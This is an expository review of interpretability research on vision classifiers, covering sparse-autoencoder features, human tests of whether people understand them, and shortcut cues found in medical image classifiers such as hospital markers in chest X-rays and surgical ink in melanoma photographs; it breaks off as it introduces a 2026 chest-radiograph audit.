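**h**′ = Σⱼ aⱼ**v**ⱼ + **c**

Here W, **b**, **c** and the directions **v**ⱼ are learned. In the original version, training minimises

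loss = ‖**h** − **h**′‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once.

This penalty also shrinks the activations of useful features. For example, if a single feature's correct activation is 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss (1 − a)² + 0.2a is lowest at a = 0.9. The penalty can also leave some features permanently inactive. The top-k version, now standard, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input, setting the others to zero. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) point out that the choice of k is arbitrary and that reconstruction gets worse if someone later uses a different k.

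The directions sometimes help explain units that can't be interpreted on their own. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found that some previously uninterpretable units help represent interpretable features.

To test whether a feature affects the decision, researchers set its activation to zero, rebuild the layer's activations and run the rest of the network. They compare the result with that of a reconstruction that keeps every feature, so that they don't mistake the autoencoder's errors for an effect of the removal. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations of vision models should always be testable through this kind of controlled experiment.

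When only the final linear layer remains, removing feature j lowers the logit of class c by exactly aⱼ(**w**_c · **v**ⱼ). Suppose aⱼ = 2, **v**ⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), and the weight vectors of the predicted class and the runner-up are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing the feature lowers the predicted class's logit by 1.2 and the runner-up's by 1.6, so the logit margin grows by 0.4. A change in one logit therefore isn't enough to show that a feature favours a class.

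The same algebra shows what a complete account of a decision would require. For the predicted class c and the runner-up r,

margin = Σⱼ aⱼ(**w**_c − **w**_r) · **v**ⱼ + (**w**_c − **w**_r) · (**h** − **h**′) + constant

The middle term comes from whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A list of features accounts for the decision only if that term and the unlisted features contribute little.

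### Removing features from an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such a test on a ConvNeXt-Tiny network. Sharma trained the network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid and describes each cell with 768 activations. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features reconstructed these activations, explaining 99.78% of their variance.

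An autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance in a classifier's activations and still miss something important. If activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an autoencoder that ignores the second direction still explains 99.75% of the variance. It would not reveal a decision boundary that depends on the second direction.

Sharma collected the 50 image patches that most activated each feature, and chose eight features that looked interpretable and varied. They included features for flap fairings, cabin windows, landing gear and the struts between a biplane's wings. None corresponded exactly to one part. The landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s, so those patches alone can't show whether it detects landing gear or something particular to that aircraft.

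Sharma then blurred the patch where each feature was most active, or the 3 by 3 block around it, and compared the effect with that of blurring a random patch or block elsewhere in the same image. In a separate test, Sharma removed the feature from all 49 grid cells without changing the image. The table shows the average reduction for the eight features. The margin here is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which equals the logit margin when the prediction is correct.

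| | True class's logit | Margin | Confidence in original class | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 0.018 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Feature's 3 by 3 block blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 0.322 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 by 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 0.059 | 4.5% |
| Feature removed from all cells | 0.098 | 0.113 | under 0.001 | 0% |

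The features clearly pointed to regions that affected the margin. Blurring the block around a feature reduced the margin more than four times as much as blurring a random block. Part of this difference may be because a random block is more likely to contain sky or runway. Blurring can also make an image unlike anything in the training set, though the random blocks partly control for that.

Removing the feature itself had a very small effect, lowering the margin by 0.113, about 2% of the reduction from blurring the block. Removing a random feature changed the margin by only 0.001. The contrast between blurring and removal was clearest for the flap-fairing feature. Blurring the block around it changed 54% of predictions, but removing it lowered the true class's logit by only 0.012. Removing a feature for the wings and engines of the Boeing 747 had the largest effect, lowering the margin by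 0.352.

Even these effects would not have shown up in the confidence, which levels off once the margin is large, so logits and margins are better measures here. The size of the intervention also matters. When Sharma removed a feature from only its most active cell, the logit fell by 0.007. This small drop is not surprising, because the network averages all 49 cells before classifying the image.

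Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many features and positions. The results fit that explanation, but removing one feature at a time can't identify the other features or show that they account for the rest of the evidence. The study covers only eight hand-picked features out of 8,192, from one autoencoder and one network, and tests each only on the images that activate it most.

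### Features that still respond to several things

The mixed responses of Sharma's features are common in vision models. Jacquier and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on a vision transformer that had learned to classify ImageNet. For each feature, they measured what share of the images that activated it came from its most common class. The average share was 24% with k = 32 and 6.5% with k = 128. Giving more weight to strong activations raised the shares to 42% and 22%, so a feature's strongest responses are more consistent than its weak ones.

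A low class share doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic, because a feature for floppy ears should respond to many breeds of dog. Jacquier and colleagues therefore also used a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. Its average was 0.35 at k = 32 and 0.16 at k = 128. They also added a penalty on features that were partly active but not among the top k. At k = 32, this raised the score to 0.47 and the class share to 38% without reducing reconstruction quality. Some of the mixing therefore came from how the autoencoder was trained rather than from the network being studied.

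The monosemanticity score can also mislead, because it relies on a network to measure how similar images are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average cosine similarity between two images' vectors was 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Almost any set of images therefore looks fairly similar in CLIP, which inflates the score. One DINOv3 feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored higher than a feature that responded to islands and musical instruments.

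Their alternative compares the sets of features active on two images, without using a second network. It divides the number of features the images share by the number active on at least one of them. If one image activates features 1 to 4 and another activates 3 to 6, the result is 2/6. A feature scores well if the images that activate it also have many other features in common. This score ranked the two DINOv3 features in the expected order.

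Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested feature descriptions more directly. Software captioned the patches of each image. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature, and described what the images had in common. A language model then used this description to predict the feature's activations on ten other images, five of which strongly activated it. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and a study with human users supported it as a measure.

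Across three vision models and three sets of images, this score did not correlate with the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and monosemanticity, nor did those measures correlate with one another. An autoencoder can therefore score well on the measure its designers chose and still produce features that are hard to describe.

### Whether repeated training finds the same features

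If a sparse autoencoder finds features that really exist in a network, it should find them again when retrained from different random starting weights. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this on vision models in *Archetypal SAE*. They matched the directions from two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, and used that average to measure stability. Identical sets of directions would score 1.

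For a top-k autoencoder trained on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the stability was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly half of the features reappear and the rest are new. The average alone isn't enough to confirm this, because it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner 60° away and none reappeared exactly. Either way, the list of features depends heavily on chance. For example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other, and its best match had a cosine of 0.58.

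Requiring every direction an autoencoder learns to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, made training runs much more consistent. The slightly relaxed version also reconstructed activations as well as ordinary autoencoders did. But consistent runs don't prove that the network itself uses these features, since a restriction can also lead every run to the same wrong answer.

More detailed evidence comes from outside image classification, mostly from language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one language model, only 2% of features closely matched those from the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the larger run's.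 Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found a reproducible set of features.

How many features appear stable across runs also depends on the settings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared between two runs only if both its encoder and decoder weights have matching partners with a cosine above 0.7, so the results depend partly on the choice of threshold. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. In the same paper, statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable.

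Unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature had little effect. Groups of unstable features also tended to occupy the same few dimensions in every run. For example, one run might divide a plane into the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another divides the same plane into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

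If this is also true of image classifiers, the result of removing a single feature may depend on which training run produced that feature, while removing a group that spans the same dimensions should give a more repeatable result. Sharma also suggests removing groups, but because the evidence for a class seems to be divided among related features.

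## Tests of whether people can understand the features

A researcher who inspects the images that most activate a feature may see a pattern that other people don't see, or one that doesn't hold for new images. To check this, experimenters show people examples of what activates a feature and ask them to predict its response to a new image. People did well in the first such experiments, but a later control experiment showed that they could make some of the predictions correctly without understanding the feature.

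### Choosing between two images

In the original test, each question is about one unit. One panel shows nine images that strongly activate the unit, and another shows nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appear between the panels. The participant picks the one they think strongly activates the unit, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed this test to measure how much feature visualisations help people. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks answered questions on 45 channels from InceptionV1. The panels contained either synthetic images or ordinary photographs. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no panels. They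 also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% of the time with synthetic images, and experts did no better than lay people. Photographs may have had an advantage because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images.

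The researchers wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, so they made the questions easy. Out of 50,000 photographs, the strongly activating test image was always among the top 110 and the weakly activating one among the bottom 20. Some participants also described a shortcut, which was to rule out a test image that clearly belonged with the weakly activating panel and choose the other.

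### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same test to compare nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and were trained on between about 1 million and 400 million images. The researchers picked about 84 random units from each network, had 30 people judge each unit, and kept the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks.

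With photographs in the panels, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time and guessed correctly on half of the other 40%. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets produced units that were easier to understand. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly below InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old.

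The researchers then made the questions about two ResNet-50 networks harder by choosing less extreme test images. People's accuracy fell sharply when these images came from the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell almost to chance if the panels contained synthetic images. An image at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than 99% of images do. People had therefore learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images, but not much about its behaviour in general.

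In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with software that measures how similar two images look. For each test image, the software calculates the image's average similarity to the strongly activating panel and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating one. The score is high when this difference is much larger for the correct image. The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 when averaged over each network's units, and at 0.80 for individual units. Random variation in the human answers limits the correlation for individual units to about 0.82.

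The researchers applied the software to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores. The project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), describes the same pattern within one ResNet-50. The network's average score rose steeply in the first epoch, then fell over the remaining 99 while accuracy improved. But the software also compares each test image with the weakly activating panel, so it can use the same shortcut as the participants.

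All these experiments tested single units, which may be polysemantic. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with directions in the activations of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of directions without using negative numbers. In three experiments with 481 participants, people understood the directions better than the units, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG16 when the researchers compared directions, but comparing units did not reveal this difference. A ranking of networks can therefore depend on what researchers count as a feature.

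### Right answers without the informative images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much the shortcut matters. They repeated the two-image test for a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating panel with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked around 25,000 out of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing from these images about what activates the unit, so they should have scored 50%.

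Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). In one example, the weakly activating panel showed corn, so a participant could tell that the unit didn't detect corn and reject the test image containing it, without knowing what the unit did detect.

The shortcut helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, which affects comparisons between them. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

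The reversal depends on the method of correction, though. If people answer some questions using the shortcut and a share of the rest through understanding, ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points available above its baseline (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%), which is practically a tie. The control shows that small differences on the original test mean little, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to understand.

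### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In one, people click where they think a feature responds in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. People can't do either task by ruling out a wrong image.

Both tasks use features from sparse autoencoders trained on each network's final representation. The researchers took 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and, for each one, picked the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a linear classifier trained on top of the network. Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and nine heatmaps showing where it responds. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the response changes.

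The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph, which participants didn't see. Let r be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and q the share below the average value. The score is

0.5 × r/q if r is below q, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (r − q)/(1 − q) otherwise

A click on a pixel with exactly the average value therefore scores 0.5. If a feature responds in one small spot, a few high values raise the average, so q might be 0.8. A click at r = 0.9 then scores 0.75. If the response is spread out and q is 0.5, the same r scores 0.9.

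Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but the average score for random clicks is 0.75 − 0.5q, which is 0.35 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. People also don't click at random. The features were important for classifying the photograph, so many of them probably respond to its main object, and someone who always clicked on that object might do well without understanding the feature. Testing a group that saw no explanation would show how much this raises scores.

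The descriptions are scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the nine photographs that show where the feature responds most. Its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

### Results for six vision transformers

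The study compared two supervised transformers, which were trained on class labels, with four foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use. Of the foundation models, CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks. The table gives each network's location score from the clicking task, multiplied by 100. The second location column shows how the same clicks score against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

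| Network | Location | Location (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

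The supervised ViT-B did better than all four similarly sized foundation models on location, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest location and agreement scores. A feature can therefore seem clear to people who are wrong about it, so a researcher's feeling that they understand a feature is poor evidence that they understand it.

The heatmaps only estimate where a feature responds, and part of the result depends on which heatmap method is used. With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised network falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP and DINOv2 are still well behind.

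The plausibility results are less sensitive to the choice of scorer. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other networks that compare images and text, including SigLIP itself. With every scorer, ViT-B came first and SigLIP last among the five networks of similar size.

The comparison may still favour the supervised networks. They learned from class labels, and the test used photographs from ImageNet, whose classes are mostly objects with familiar names. Foundation models also have to represent many things that ImageNet labels don't cover.

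### What predicted understanding

Features were easier to understand in networks whose features responded in a small area. The researchers measured this from the heatmaps with

H = (√n − S/L) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, S is the sum of their values and L is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, H is 1 if only one pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are. Across the six networks, average H had a correlation of 0.91 with location score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

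This may partly reflect the explanations rather than the features. Participants saw heatmaps, and a compact bright spot shows them where to look. In the 2023 experiment, where people saw no heatmaps, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit. That analysis compared units within each network, so the two results don't directly conflict.

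Understanding was also better for networks that agree with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. The correlations with the three measures were about 0.85 on one set of human judgements and 0.6 to 0.7 on a second set, where they were too low to be statistically significant with six networks. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict understanding.

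Performance on ImageNet classification, on labelling every pixel of a scene, or on grouping the parts of an object did not correlate significantly with how well people understood a network's features either. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's capability and how well people understand its features are largely independent. Their six networks are too few to establish this, because a correlation must then be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The correlations for ImageNet classification and scene labelling were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. This would fit the automated scores of 835 networks, in which more accurate classifiers did worse, although those scores came from single units and the older test.

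The same caution applies to the positive findings. The main analysis contains 27 correlations, so one or two could pass the 5% threshold by chance. Networks with compact features may also be the ones that agree with people about categories, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Dependence on the autoencoders

Participants judged features that a particular autoencoder recovered from one layer of each network. These autoencoders explained between 71% and 90% of the variance in the activations. When Colin and colleagues retrained them from different random starting weights, the share of features with a reasonably close match in the new set ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Counting only the matched features changed no network's location score by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead of the foundation models, so unstable features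 don't explain the main result. DINOv2 had the most stable features but the lowest location score, which shows that people can't necessarily understand a feature just because it reappears reliably.

The number of features might also matter, and every autoencoder in the study had ten times as many features as the layer had activations. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the corresponding features changed. For CLIP and DINOv2, autoencoders of moderate size gave the best results, and adding more features could worsen the match between features and attributes.

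### From naming a feature to predicting a class

Someone who can name a feature may still be unable to predict how strongly it responds. In a small study by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants recognised that one autoencoder feature responded to branches and another to water. When they predicted how active each feature would be on new images, the average correlation with the actual activations was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water.

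Predicting the class is harder still, because it depends on the sum of many features' effects on the logits. Suppose a person perfectly understands two features, which add 2 and 1 to the cat logit's lead over the dog logit. Another 50 features that nobody can name each subtract 0.07, or 3.5 in total. If nothing else contributes, the dog logit is ahead by 0.5 and the classifier outputs "dog", although both features the person understands favour "cat". Sharma's aircraft experiments suggest that evidence can be spread across many features like this.

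Colin and colleagues chose features that contribute to the classifier's predictions, but they didn't ask participants which class a feature favours, how much it contributes or what would change the prediction. Other researchers have given people explanations of a model and asked them to predict its final decisions on text, tables or images. Borowski and colleagues reviewed those experiments and found only slightly more studies in which explanations helped than studies with inconclusive or negative results.

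## Failures found in medical image classifiers

A network that detects disease in X-rays can do well on test images and still rely on something unrelated to the disease, such as a marker in the corner of the image. Because training uses any cue that predicts the labels, the decision boundary can depend on the marker. In the studies below, the melanoma classifier was an approved medical product, and the others were research models.

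### Pneumonia classifiers and the hospital of origin

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, and measured its AUROC by comparing its scores on pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without.

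| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 93.1% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 80.5% |
| NIH alone | 73.3% |
| Indiana (external) | 81.5% |

The combined figure is higher than either hospital's own because many of its comparisons are between images from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs look like, therefore has an AUROC of about (91% + 80%)/2 ≈ 86%. Zech and colleagues measured 86.1% for this rule.

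A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. The researchers trained one to do this, and it was right on more than 99.9% of test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens weren't necessary, though, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network perfectly separated images from two departments within Mount Sinai. The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used different makes of scanner and that one stored its pictures with inverted colours.

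These results don't prove that the pneumonia classifier used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |
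| 1% / 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 5% / 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% / 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals used in training and the worse it did on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network's decision boundary depended on the hospital, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

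The predicted probabilities were also misleading at new hospitals. The slope on a reliability diagram should be 1, but it was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the reverse. Differences in labelling probably contributed, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

### COVID-19 classifiers and laterality markers

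In 2020, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in radiographs, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The AUROC was 99.2% on new images from the same sources but 76% on images from Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, and the AUROC of these networks fell from 99.5% to 70% when they were tested on the first collection. The Spanish images all came from one region, so drawing both classes from the same region didn't prevent a similar drop.

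The researchers first looked for the cues with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the laterality markers (the left and right labels), the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the markers and the image borders.

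Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images directly. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The table shows the results they reported. Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5.

| Image and change | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
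|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Negative, with the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| Negative, with shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

Swapping in the marker alone moved a negative image from near certainty almost exactly to the decision boundary. When the researchers swapped in 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the image's log odds more than the marker did. Swapping the marker out of the positive image removed more than half of the log odds, but the probability stayed close to 1. A clinician who saw only the confidence would not have noticed how much of it came from the marker.

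Testing at another hospital can still miss such cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so even the external AUROC of 76% may partly reflect shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might perform well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

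Better data collection may remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets may still contain other cues, such as markers.

Few of these classifiers seem to have reached patients. DeGrave said clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked. Several hospitals had installed one such model, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

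### Surgical ink and melanoma scores

The melanoma classifier was a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 close-up photographs of skin. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected the network's answers. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the pictures to remove the markings.

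| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles called melanoma | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 96.9% |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 92.2% |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 99.3% |

Because the moles were the same, the ink is the most likely cause of the additional false alarms. Heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the ink. The researchers suggest that ink was common in the training photographs of melanomas, but they didn't confirm this. Cropping the photographs gave better results than leaving out the ink, so the surrounding skin may have contained other misleading cues.

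The AUROC fell by less than five points, but false alarms more than tripled. The ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so their ranking stayed largely the same, but many benign moles moved past the fixed cut-off. This was an experiment on an approved product, not a report of harm to patients.

### What explanations reveal when nobody suspects the cue

Winkler and colleagues suspected the ink before they looked at any heatmaps, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected differences between the collections. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who have no such suspicion.

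In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a cue in one class of training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the class with the planted cue. They counted it as sound if no cue changed the classification in this way for more than 10% of images.

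When an image contained the tag, heatmaps from faulty networks highlighted it, but heatmaps from sound networks often did too. The table shows how closely the gradient heatmap matched one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 |

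A highlighted tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the tag. If none of the images under review contains the tag, the heatmaps can't highlight it. The heatmaps of the faulty and sound networks did differ on such images, but a reviewer normally has no second network to compare. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

The researchers also tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when given examples of them. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty and sound networks gave similar results.

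In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew about the possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
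| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores trusted the faulty network slightly less than the sound one, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. The participants judged dog pictures, so the study doesn't measure how radiologists would do with X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and argues that some kinds may reveal unknown cues after all.

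### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

If people can't reliably find the false cue, a hospital could use the classifier's confidence to decide which images a clinician should check. Albzour and Lam tested this in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), using 917 images of single cervical cells, 675 of them abnormal. They trained two small transformers for the study and compared the better one, Swin-Tiny, with an ensemble that averaged both models' softmax values.

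| | Swin-Tiny | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Images referred to catch every error | 81.7% | 27.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |

With the averaged softmax values, all 25 errors were among the least confident 27.2% of images. A clinician could catch them all by checking about 249 images, and the classifier would label the other 668 correctly. Swin-Tiny made at least one of its errors with very high confidence, so a clinician would have to check more than four fifths of the images to catch all of its errors.

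Averaging helps because the two networks seldom make the same confident mistake. If one assigns a wrong class a confidence of 0.99 and the other assigns it 0.40, the average is about 0.70, which is low enough for the image to be referred. Averaging also lowers the confidence of some correct answers. Both networks were already underconfident before temperature scaling, which may be why averaging made calibration worse even though it improved the ranking.

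The 27.2% is optimistic, because Albzour and Lam found the cut-off using the correct answers. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, finding no errors in 668 images would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.45%. The averaged classifier also missed more abnormal cells overall, and in screening a missed abnormality is usually worse than a false alarm. Abnormal cells made up 74% of the images, whereas most samples in real screening are normal. All the images came from one dataset, so the test doesn't show whether confidence would still identify the errors at another laboratory.

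### Confidence and heatmaps at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a November 2026 audit, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer at NIH to detect findings such as fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They then tested both research models on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

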